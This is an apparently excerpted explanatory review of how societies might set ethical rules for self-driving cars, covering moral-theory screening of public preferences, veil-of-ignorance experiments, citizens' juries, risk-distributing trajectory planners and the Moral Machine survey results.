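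A popular preference gains support from each ethical theory that agrees with it. Policymakers should dismiss a preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however many people share it. When some theories support a popular preference and others reject it, Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for deciding, but they suggest giving more weight to theories that capture the public's views. They also want data on the software's behavior to be collected and audited once the cars are on the road.

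### More lives, younger lives, women's lives

Savulescu and colleagues apply CREP to preferences that the Moral Machine experiment found around the world, including those for saving larger groups, younger people and women, and they start by screening these preferences. Most of the game's players were young men who had chosen to take part, but nearly half a million players also gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed any of the preferences. They conclude that the preferences are probably global. That conclusion is too strong, because a woman of 70 who plays an online game about car crashes may not think like other women of 70, and a larger sample of such players wouldn't reveal the difference.

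They then compare the preferences with utilitarianism, with the Kantian refusal to trade one person's rights for the good of others, and with contractualism. On a simplified reading of Rawls, contractualists want the rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person in the crash they would be.

| Preference | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Kantians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
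| Save more people | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Keep |
| Save the young | Agree | Probably agree if the age gap is large | Disagree | Deliberate further |
| Save women | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Reject |
| Save people without a disability | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | Disagree | Deliberate further |

A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, so that everyone has an equal chance. Savulescu and colleagues reply that hardly anyone accepts this. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in intensive care for newborns, 107 of 109 participants would send a lifeboat to five people rather than toss a coin between them and one person. But as with donor kidneys, the lifeboat comparison fits a car that must hit one group or the other better than it fits a car that swerves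 onto a pavement.

The same participants were less consistent about length of life. They favoured an infant who would live much longer than another, but mostly preferred a coin toss when the choice was between 40 and 41 years of life. Savulescu and colleagues infer that a car might save a child of 10 rather than a person of 80, but choose at random between a child of 10 and a person of 20. Engineers would then need to set a cut-off for the difference in age instead of a single weight for youth. If the cut-off were 30 years, a car that mistook a man of 45 for 38 could wrongly choose at random between him and a child of 10.

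All three theories count against favouring women, so CREP rejects that preference regardless of its popularity. A utilitarian who counts years of life might object that women outlive men, but she can still reject sex as a criterion if she ignores small differences, as the participants did with 40 and 41 years. Whether disability should count depends on facts that many people get wrong. The participants always favoured infants without a disability, even over those with a mild one, but disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. Savulescu and colleagues want better data before anyone decides whether the preference is more than prejudice.

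The results are sensible, but it isn't obvious that the procedure produces them. Utilitarians and contractualists outvote Kantians on saving more people, and probably also on saving the young when the age gap is large. Savulescu and colleagues keep the first preference and send the second back for discussion. They can argue that it is hard to decide which age gaps matter, but a committee with other sympathies could have used the same table to keep both preferences or neither.

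### What citizens can justify to each other

A Kantian has no reason to accept a car's setting just because two other moral theories favor it. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, think that a democracy owes her a reason, because the setting affects her right to life. They start from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the idea that thoughtful people in a free society will always hold incompatible religions and philosophies. They conclude that the state shouldn't justify a law about basic rights with premises that only one of these supports.

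Public deliberation should use public reason, which means arguing from commitments that all reasonable citizens share. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian may each believe, for different reasons, that the state must protect people from injury. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. A minister could defend a setting by appealing to this consensus, but not by claiming that well-being is all that matters.

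Brändle and Schmidt set out four rules for reasoning from these commitments. Researchers must first find out which ones people share, through sociology as well as philosophy. They then gather all the commitments relevant to self-driving cars and try to fit them together. A right to mobility, for example, conflicts with the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. Any commitment can be revised, and society should adopt the most plausible system that results. Brändle and Schmidt treat the Moral Machine's findings as one source of judgements for this process, not as grounds for programming a car.

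They expect a setting justified in this way to last. If two political camps merely strike a bargain over whom cars should protect, the stronger camp will reopen it after the next election. Citizens have less reason to reopen a setting they can derive from their own convictions.

If the shared commitments turn out to be few and vague, the state could hold cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers, which Brändle and Schmidt regard as a stopgap. Traffic law relies on skills such as anticipatory driving that are hard to put into code, and copying it would waste the chance to give cars better rules than people can follow. If citizens couldn't agree on what makes a human driver good enough, the state would have no standard for licensing the cars. Brändle and Schmidt accept that the result could be a ban, though they doubt that any society would reject the technology for long.

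In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez move further from moral theory. They think a driver faces a moral question when she asks what she should do, given that other people's interests matter in themselves. A legislature faces a political question about what to do, given the community's ends and its means of achieving them. On this view, legislators take the public's moral views into account as facts but don't have to follow them. A parliament that wanted to save as many lives as possible might give pedestrians priority in most circumstances because they are more vulnerable, and because everyone walks on some days and rides on others.

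Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would ask respondents to reflect on the public good and the values of their community, rather than asking them whom a car should hit. They recommend consensus conferences, at which members of the public question experts and then try to agree on recommendations.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues avoid the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians, but only by assuming that a community has ends which someone can identify and rank. They call identifying and ranking those ends a mainly empirical problem and leave it aside. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that the approach can't properly distinguish legitimate authority from illegitimate. If a community's highest end were to preserve the privileges of one caste, a setting that protected that caste would be good politics by this standard, even if it were morally appalling.

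### Whether reflection changes people's answers

All these proposals assume that people will change at least some of their answers when they think harder. Psychologists have tested this by putting participants behind a veil of ignorance. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) includes a dilemma in which a self-driving car can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes how one version with 735 participants worked.

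One group imagined having an equal chance of being any of ten people, one passenger and nine pedestrians, and said what they would want the car to do for their own sake. A control group did the same exercise with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. Both groups then judged whether it was morally acceptable to program a car to minimise deaths. The first group approved more. Since both groups had worked with probabilities and taken other people's perspectives, impartiality seems to explain the difference.

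Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles*, object that participants' odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian were uneven. Someone who will probably be a pedestrian has a selfish reason to want the car to save pedestrians. When Martin and colleagues gave participants an even chance of being either, so that neither option was safer for them, participants still valued cars that save the most people above cars that protect their passengers.

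Giving people even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian shows whether they care about the number of people harmed when they have nothing to gain. But unlike 1 in 10 odds of being the passenger, even odds aren't impartial between persons, because they give the lone passenger as much weight as all nine pedestrians together.

Seeing both sides may also narrow the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, report that giving participants access to every perspective makes their choices consistent with their moral judgements. If so, the reluctance that Bonnefon and colleagues found may have come partly from asking people to imagine themselves only as passengers. Seeing only one side has a limited effect, though. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral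 dilemmas* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which participants cast as passengers were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those cast as pedestrians, but most of the "passengers" would still have sacrificed the passenger.

The most detailed figures come from a dilemma about ventilators. During the pandemic, Huang and colleagues asked Americans whether it was acceptable for a doctor to give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old rather than a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Some participants were first asked to imagine that they had an even chance of being either patient. With those odds, saving the younger patient would give them an average of 27.5 more years of life, and saving the older one 7.5. The table shows how many in each age group then judged it acceptable to save the younger patient.

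| Age of participant | Without the veil | After the veil |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The disagreement between young and old disappeared. The figures for the oldest group come from only 73 people without the veil and 37 with it, after Huang and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a comprehension question. With those people included, the share among the over-60s still rose considerably, from 33% to 55%.

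But the veil didn't produce a consensus. Across all ages, approval rose from 53% to 61%, so nearly four in ten participants still thought it wrong to favour the younger patient. Some of them had chosen that option for their own sake from behind the veil, where 77% chose it. Apparently, people can think a rule unfair even when they know it would serve them best if they might be anyone. Self-interest explains part of the disagreement about age, but a sincere moral disagreement remains when self-interest is removed.

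How researchers lift the veil may matter too. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) gave 239 Italians a series of crash scenarios, revealing a little more each time about who they might be in the crash. Participants made fewer utilitarian choices when they were personally involved, and the effect of the veil seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information. CREP's screening is supposed to catch such order effects, so answers from behind a veil would need the same checks as any others.

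These experiments also test only part of what deliberation involves. Each participant answered a questionnaire alone, without hearing objections from other people, such as cyclists or parents.

### Citizens' debates on driverless cars

Members of the public have discussed driverless cars face to face. In 2018 and 2019, the British government and Sciencewise, a programme that pays for public dialogues, held workshops with about 150 people in several parts of the country. Among other conditions, participants wanted proof that the cars were safe and secure, and clear rules on who would be accountable for a crash. At about the same time, the French organisation Missions Publiques ran citizens' debates on driverless mobility in several countries.

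These events dealt mainly with whether and how to introduce the cars. They don't seem to have produced a weight for anyone's life, or even a ranking of the considerations that should determine such a weight. That may be because of what the organisers asked, but it also fits the polls in which few people named ethical dilemmas as their main worry.

A jury on ethical settings would need a narrower task. Its members might find it easier to choose principles than to judge hundreds of crashes. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* argues that, for AI generally, the public can evaluate principles more easily than large sets of individual choices because principles are easier to understand. For example, members could debate whether age should ever count, and a later survey could ask how much weight it should have if it does.

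### Who picks the theories, and who is bound

Whoever draws up the list of theories has a good deal of control over the result. CREP's Kantians object to counting lives, but the deontologists Bergmann and colleagues have in mind accept it when the car will hit someone anyway. Whether the theories agree on counting lives therefore depends on which of these groups a committee invites.

Utilitarianism and contractualism are not fully independent sources of evidence either. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the utilitarian rule, which gives the highest average benefit. Rawls thought they would choose whatever was best for the worst-off person. Suppose a car is heading for five pedestrians. If it stays on course, each pedestrian has a 30% chance of surviving and the passenger is safe. If it swerves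 into a wall, the pedestrians are safe and the passenger has a 20% chance of surviving. Harsanyi's rule favours swerving, which leads to 0.8 deaths on average instead of 3.5. Rawls's rule, applied to chances of survival, favours staying on course, because the worst-off person then has a 30% chance instead of 20%. An organiser who opens a citizens' jury with an equal-chance exercise is therefore already leaning towards Harsanyi's rule.

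When ethical theories disagree, CREP's suggestion to favour those that match public opinion is nearly circular. If 70% of people want cars to save children and only utilitarians agree with them, utilitarianism gains weight because it matches the survey, and is then used to support the survey's answer. The procedure is most useful for removing preferences that no serious theory supports. It may add little to the original poll on age, where guidance would be most useful.

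Organisers can choose participants by lottery and pay them, which helps to include people who wouldn't otherwise volunteer. They can also make sure to include people who don't drive, but they can't easily include young children, who appear in many of the dilemmas. Confident speakers may sway the rest, and discussion can leave a group with a more extreme view than its members started with. Running several juries separately, with different moderators, would show whether people changed their minds because of the arguments or because of who was in the room.

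Even when the members of a well-run jury agree, they may fail to persuade the public. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the repeal in 2018. In Ontario, 94 of the 103 members of a citizens' assembly backed a new voting system, but 63% of voters rejected it in 2007. The Ontario members may well have been right, since they had studied the subject for months and the voters hadn't.

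Savulescu and colleagues accept that the public must have the final say through democratic politics. On that view, a jury's recommendation about cars is not binding until a legislature or a referendum adopts it. Brändle and Schmidt would add that a setting is justified to people who took no part only if its reasons rest on commitments they already share. Researchers could check this by giving the jury's reasons to a new representative sample. If support for a setting rose from 50% to 80% among the jurors but only to 53% in the sample, the rest of the country would not share the jury's agreement.

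## The case for regulating risk instead of choosing victims

Some philosophers and engineers think societies should concentrate on how self-driving cars should distribute risk in everyday driving. A car seldom has to choose a victim, but on every street it adjusts its speed, distance from other vehicles and position in the lane. Each adjustment makes a crash slightly more likely for some people and slightly less likely for others. A citizens' jury that can't agree on whether a car should spare a child or an adult might still agree on how much room it should leave when overtaking a cyclist.

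Goodall (2020), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, accepts that dilemmas are useful for stress-testing ethical theories. But he wants engineers to treat the ethics of driving as risk management, because they can express risks in numbers that other people can inspect and adjust. He thinks the risk a car imposes on someone should depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they accepted the risk voluntarily. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds a political reason, which Krügel (2024) summarises in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Himmelreich thinks people are unlikely ever to agree on the right answer to a trolley problem. He sees how cars should work as a political question, where the aim is a solution that most people can accept.

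### Half a metre from a cyclist

Safety standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Management Core*). Engineers usually multiply the two, so a 1% chance of an injury with a severity of 0.5 carries the same risk as a 5% chance of one with a severity of 0.1.

Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. The self-driving car can leave the cyclist 1 metre of room, or move further out and leave her 1.5 metres. The table shows invented figures for 100 million such overtakes. They assume that each car carries one person, that half of the collisions with the cyclist seriously injure her, and that a collision between the cars gives each person in them a one-in-ten chance of serious injury.

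| Per 100 million overtakings | 1 metre from the cyclist | 1.5 metres from the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 40 | 20 |
| Collisions with the oncoming car | 10 | 40 |
| All collisions | 50 | 60 |
| Cyclists seriously injured | 20 | 10 |
| Oncoming drivers seriously injured | 1 | 4 |
| Passengers of the self-driving car seriously injured | 1 | 4 |
| All serious injuries | 22 | 18 |

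A manufacturer that wanted to minimize collisions would choose the narrow gap, while one that wanted to minimize serious injuries would choose the wide one. If the oncoming car carried three people instead of one, the narrow gap would also cause fewer injuries, 24 compared with 26.

Each overtaking carries little danger, but the risks add up. If cars overtake a commuter in this way 100 times a day on 250 days a year, her yearly chance of a serious injury is about 1 in 200 with the narrow gap and 1 in 400 with the wide one. The extra half metre also moves some of the danger to drivers coming the other way, who have no say. Over 100 million overtakings, the wider gap spares ten cyclists and injures six people in cars. Nobody can name these people in advance, which makes the decision easier to accept than a dilemma, but the manufacturer has still decided which group will suffer more.

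### Whether a car will ever have to choose

David Twohig, the former Waymo employee whose views Caradisiac reported in August 2026, would say there are only ordinary risks to discuss, since in theory a self-driving car can always prevent the crash. Himmelreich argues more carefully for a similar conclusion. In a true dilemma, the car can't avoid a crash but still has enough control to choose between two victims. These conditions rarely coincide, because a car with enough time and grip for a controlled swerve can usually avoid hitting anyone. Another philosopher, Rebecca Davnall, argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash because of the way cars handle.

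Davnall's argument is more convincing in town than on fast roads. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 4 metres from 30 km/h, but needs 48 metres from 100 km/h. Moving 2 metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds if the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 5 metres per second squared. In that time the car travels 7 metres at 30 km/h and 25 metres at 100 km/h. On a fast road it can therefore steer around someone it can't stop for, and if someone else is standing there, its settings determine which of them it hits.

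Such cases may be extremely rare, and Waymo's experience so far can't show that they never happen. The company has driven 200 million autonomous miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). If a true dilemma came up once in a billion miles, an invented rate, there would be an 82% chance that Waymo had not met one yet. But Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, judging by the road deaths and death rate in Defant's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026). If self-driving cars did all of that driving, they would face about 3,300 dilemmas a year at that rate. Krügel also considers dilemmas very unlikely on any one trip but apparently inevitable once the cars are widespread.

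Self-driving cars still crash. San Vicente (2026), in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents*, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, according to the American insurers' road safety institute. Wilson (2025), in *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, notes that Waymo says it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. A crash poses no dilemma if the car had nowhere else to go, but a company that expects a death can't rule out that one of its cars will have to choose between two fatal collisions.

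So the claim that a car will never have to choose is probably false, though dilemmas may still deserve less attention than they get. In a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair insist that the public has to decide whom to save and whom to kill. That decision would affect who dies in dilemmas more than how many people die. Human-driven cars were involved in nearly all of the 39,254 American road deaths in 2024, so making ordinary driving 1% safer would save about 390 people a year.

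### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a trajectory planner, the program that decides where a car will be over the next few seconds. It is designed to distribute risk fairly and follows five principles: keep the overall risk low, protect whoever could be hurt worst, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk.

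At each time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user. A neural network, a program that has learned from recorded traffic, predicts where the others will go and how uncertain that is. From this the planner calculates the probability of a collision. To estimate the harm, it first calculates how abruptly the crash would change a road user's velocity:

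Δv = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the road user's mass and speed, m₂ and v₂ are the other party's, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner converts each change into a harm value between 0 and 1, using curves that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash reports, one for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The calculation does not use age, sex or other personal characteristics.

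For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause at every moment of the trajectory, and keeps only the highest result. A car that follows a cyclist too closely for five seconds therefore scores no worse than one that does so for half a second.

Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level, and the car may take it only if nothing better is available. Among valid trajectories, the car takes the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If no trajectory is valid, it ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone:

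J = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁D

*B* is the average risk across all road users, and *E* is the average difference in risk between any two of them. *M* is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. *D* is a discount for responsibility, which reduces how much a road user's risk counts by a share *r*. This share is 0 for someone who has done nothing to cause the danger and is always below 1. The table applies these terms to the overtaking example, assuming that the cyclist is breaking a traffic rule and has an *r* of 0.5.

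| Term | 1 metre from the cyclist | 1.5 metres from the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, average risk | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| *E*, average difference in risk | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| *M*, greatest possible harm | the same | the same |
| *D*, discount for the cyclist's responsibility | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| *B* − *D* | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The risks are per 100 million overtakings. If the cyclist has done nothing wrong, there is no discount and both *B* and *E* favour the wide gap. If she is at fault, *B* − *D* slightly favours the narrow gap, but *E* still favours the wide one. The car then gives her the extra half metre if w₂ is more than about 4% of w₁.

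Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users to get *B*, but their printed formula for *D* lacks this division. As printed, the formula would make *B* − *D* fall as the danger to a rule-breaker rose. With three road users and an *r* of 0.5, it would favor endangering the cyclist. They say the planner should never do this, so the table divides *D* by three as well.

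Giving every principle the same weight doesn't give them the same influence, because their influence also depends on the power γ. In the example, the greatest possible harm is 0.5, while the average risk is about 7 in 100 million. With equal weights and a γ of 1, *M* would be almost seven million times as large as *B*, so a tiny reduction in the worst possible injury would outweigh almost any reduction in average risk. The two terms become similar in size only when γ is about 24.

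### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

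Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed pedestrians, cyclists and other road users to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a crash injures them more severely.

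This comparison favours the ethical planner, because the researchers measured risk with the same model the planner uses to minimise it. The harm from the simulated crashes is a more independent test. It mostly confirmed the result, but for pedestrians and cyclists the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the tests haven't yet shown that the planner prevents injuries to the people it is most supposed to protect.

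*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a newer paper, supports the general idea with simulations of an egoistic planner, an altruistic one and a collective one that counts everyone's risk. Under the collective planner, the car accepted slightly more risk and the risk to everyone else fell considerably. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put too much of the risk on its own car. If these results hold on real roads, a society could protect other people without asking passengers to accept much more risk.

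### Where a society's values would enter

Geisslinger and colleagues don't say what the weights or the maximum acceptable risk should be. They want all road users to agree on these numbers, and expect that countries, cultures or even individuals may choose differently. The table lists the numbers a society would have to supply and how they affect the overtaking example.

| Number | Question for the society | Effect in the example |
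|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceptable risk | How much danger may a car impose on anyone to save time? | A limit of 15 in 100 million rules out the narrow gap, and a limit of 5 keeps the car behind the cyclist |
| Weight of travel time against risk | Among permitted risks, how much is a minute worth? | A higher weight makes the car overtake sooner |
| w₂ compared with w₁ | How much total safety should people give up to share risk more evenly? | A higher w₂ favours the wide gap |
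| w₃ and γ | How much should a terrible but very unlikely injury count? | A higher w₃ makes the car pass more slowly |
| Responsibility, *r* | How much protection should someone lose by breaking a rule? | If w₂ is 0, an *r* above 0.4 gives the cyclist the narrow gap |

Some values would require changing the formula itself. The planner treats each vehicle as one road user, so an oncoming car carrying four people counts no more than the same car carrying one. A society that wanted the number of people to count would have to add a term for it to the formula, and the car would have to estimate that number.

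At present, manufacturers choose the most important of these numbers. As Salem and colleagues point out, the EU regulation on self-driving cars requires manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, although nobody has defined precisely how much risk is unreasonable. Salem and colleagues think setting the criteria requires negotiation across society. Governments already do something similar when they set speed limits, which trade safety against travel time for everyone. A regulator could check some of the results without inspecting the software, for instance by measuring how much room a company's cars leave cyclists.

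But a maximum risk per manoeuvre doesn't limit how often a car takes that risk. The commuter whom cars overtake 25,000 times a year could be in serious danger even if each manoeuvre stayed below the limit. A regulator would probably also need to limit the total risk that a fleet imposes on each group of road users.

The planner also doesn't avoid dilemmas. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can't stop. Staying in the lane gives her a risk of 0.5, and swerving gives an adult on the pavement a risk of 0.4. Both exceed any sensible maximum, so the planner compares only their risk costs. Suppose it gives the child an *r* of 0.5 for running into the road, the greatest possible harm is the same either way, and w₁ is 1. Leaving out the car's own passengers, the cost is 0.125 + 0.5w₂ for staying and 0.2 + 0.4w₂ for swerving. The car swerves towards the adult if w₂ is more than 0.75 and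 otherwise stays in its lane.

A society that had agreed on w₂ while thinking about cyclists would thus have decided whom the car hits, perhaps without noticing. It would also have given a child less protection because she didn't look. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that responsibility is more complicated than their formula, since a pedestrian may run into the road because someone is chasing her. Separate weights for emergencies could solve this, but then the society would have to discuss dilemmas after all.

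### Crossing a double yellow line

Even in everyday traffic, people may disagree about more than risk. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on self-driving cars, twelve from universities and six from industry. They showed the experts a scenario in which a self-driving car is taking a commuter to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the road has solid double yellow lines, which drivers may not cross.

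The experts consistently put safety first, but many of their other reasons conflicted. Waiting behind the cyclist respects the law, but it delays the passenger and may make the cyclist feel pressured. If the car would otherwise travel at 40 km/h, each kilometre behind her adds a minute and a half to the trip. The experts were fairly flexible about the law, and Suryana and colleagues propose letting a car depart from a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would defeat more important values.

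Many human drivers would cross the line, but a company that programs thousands of cars to cross it has decided that the law doesn't apply to its cars in certain places. Parliament could change the rule for cyclists on such roads, and everyone would then know what to expect. The interviews also can't show what the public would accept, since Suryana and colleagues chose the participants for their expertise.

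### Lane positions in eight countries

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries a simpler question. They showed participants a self-driving car, either empty or with a passenger, and asked where in its lane it should drive.

Krügel's earlier German survey used a task of this kind with 1,807 people. Each participant saw the yellow car between two other road users and could move it to any of 99 positions. They were told that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the yellow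 car's passenger, although this increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% knew that the middle was safest for the passenger, so they had probably accepted the extra risk knowingly.

The eight-country results were similar. In every country, the vast majority of participants considered how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it was, and national averages hardly differed in this respect. The conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues had found between the car people approve of and the one they want for themselves was absent in all eight countries. Participants gave cyclists no more protection than the cyclists' greater vulnerability explained. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on risk than on crashes.

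This is good evidence that people in different countries reason about everyday risk in a similar way. It also gives engineers a reason to revise planners that ignore how many people are in a vehicle. But participants gave up very little when they moved the car, since they knew a collision was unlikely wherever they put it. They might be less generous if their own car drove that way every day.

Similar national averages can also hide disagreement within each country. If half of a country's participants chose position 30 and half chose 70, the average would be 50, the same as if everyone had chosen 50. People who agree about lane position may also disagree about whom to spare. Two participants could both give a full car more room than a nearly empty one, yet disagree about whether a child should count for more than an adult, or whether a pedestrian loses protection by crossing unlawfully.

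Lane position also allows compromise, unlike a dilemma in which the car must hit either a child or an adult. If some residents want cars to leave cyclists 1 metre and others want 1.5 metres, a regulator can require 1.25 metres and give both groups part of what they asked for.

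## Whether people agree, within and between countries

Dilemmas don't allow such a compromise, so a society needs more agreement to set a single rule for them than to regulate everyday risk. Researchers have looked for that agreement mainly with the Moral Machine.

### Forty million decisions

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, analyse about 2.3 million people's answers to an online game. They launched it in English in June 2016 and later translated it into nine other languages. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses whether the car stays on course or swerves. Either way, one group of one to five characters dies and another survives. The 20 characters include a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Players made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories.

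A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and two deal with each of six features: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, for instance, the groups are the same size and have the same mix of men and women, but one is younger. The software also randomly varies three other things: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing on green or red. Together with the six features, these make nine preferences to measure, and there are about 26 million possible dilemmas.

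Awad and colleagues measured each preference by its average marginal component effect (AMCE). For youth, this is the chance that players spare a younger group minus the chance that they spare an older one, averaged over all the other features. In the example below, which uses invented answers, two groups of pedestrians are crossing and the three situations are equally common.

| Who has a green light | Players spare the younger group | Players spare the older group | Difference |
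|---|---|---|---|
| Only the younger group | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| There are no lights | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Only the older group | 55% | 45% | 0.1 |

The AMCE is the average of the three differences, (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.47. It matches none of the three situations, and it depends on how often each appears. If the designers showed the last one twice as often as each of the others, the AMCE would fall to 0.38 without anyone changing their mind.

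Certain dilemmas about age are equivalent in rational choice models, but *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) found that players treated them differently when the children were crossing illegally. A car programmed with the average preference for youth would therefore protect some children more than the players wanted and others less.

The actual AMCE for youth is 0.49. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the chances of sparing each group add up to 100%, and a difference of 0.49 means players spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The table gives all nine preferences, with the other values rounded.

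| Players tended to spare | AMCE | How it varies between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | about 0.6 | Much weaker in the Southern group |
| More people rather than fewer | about 0.5 | Stronger in individualistic countries |
| Younger people rather than older | 0.49 | Much weaker in the Eastern group, stronger in the Southern |
| Lawful pedestrians rather than unlawful | about 0.35 | Similar in all three groups, but stronger in richer countries |
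| People of higher status rather than lower | about 0.35 | Weaker in the Eastern group, stronger in the Southern |
| Fit people rather than large | about 0.15 | Strongest in the Southern group |
| Women rather than men | about 0.1 | Strongest in the Southern group |
| Pedestrians rather than passengers | about 0.1 | Similar in all three groups |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | about 0.05 | Slightly stronger in the Western group |

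Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. Players were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult. They spared criminals less often than dogs, which suggests that some players were not answering as they would vote on a traffic law.

### Three groups of countries

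Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 players. They rescaled the AMCEs so that each preference varied equally across countries, then used a program that repeatedly merged the countries with the most similar profiles until three large groups remained. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some territories that France once governed. The same groups appeared among players who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation probably doesn't explain the grouping.

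The position of a country with few players is less certain than the map suggests. The number of players per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people play one session each, they make about 200 decisions about age, and chance alone could shift the country's AMCE for youth by about 0.12 in either direction. That is a large error because most countries' values lie between roughly 0.35 and 0.65.

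Several features of a country help predict its players' answers. Awad and colleagues report rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings of countries match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Countries that differ more from the United States in culture also differ more from it in moral preferences (0.49). Players in individualistic countries care more about saving the greater number and about saving the young. Awad and colleagues link the weaker preference for the young in collectivistic countries to the respect for elders that those cultures expect. Players in countries with more economic inequality have a stronger preference for saving people of higher status (0.41), and players in countries where women have better survival prospects have a stronger preference for saving women (0.29). Players in countries with weak institutions are more forgiving of pedestrians who cross on red,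 presumably because they see more people break rules and fewer get punished.

A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank, so a government couldn't infer its citizens' preferences from its country's inequality figures or rule-of-law score. But the correlations are evidence that the game measured something real, because random clicking wouldn't correlate with national statistics.

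### Differences in strength and in direction

Maps of the Moral Machine's results make countries' preferences look more different than they are. The project's website rescales each preference so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for four of the 117 countries.

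| Preference for sparing | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
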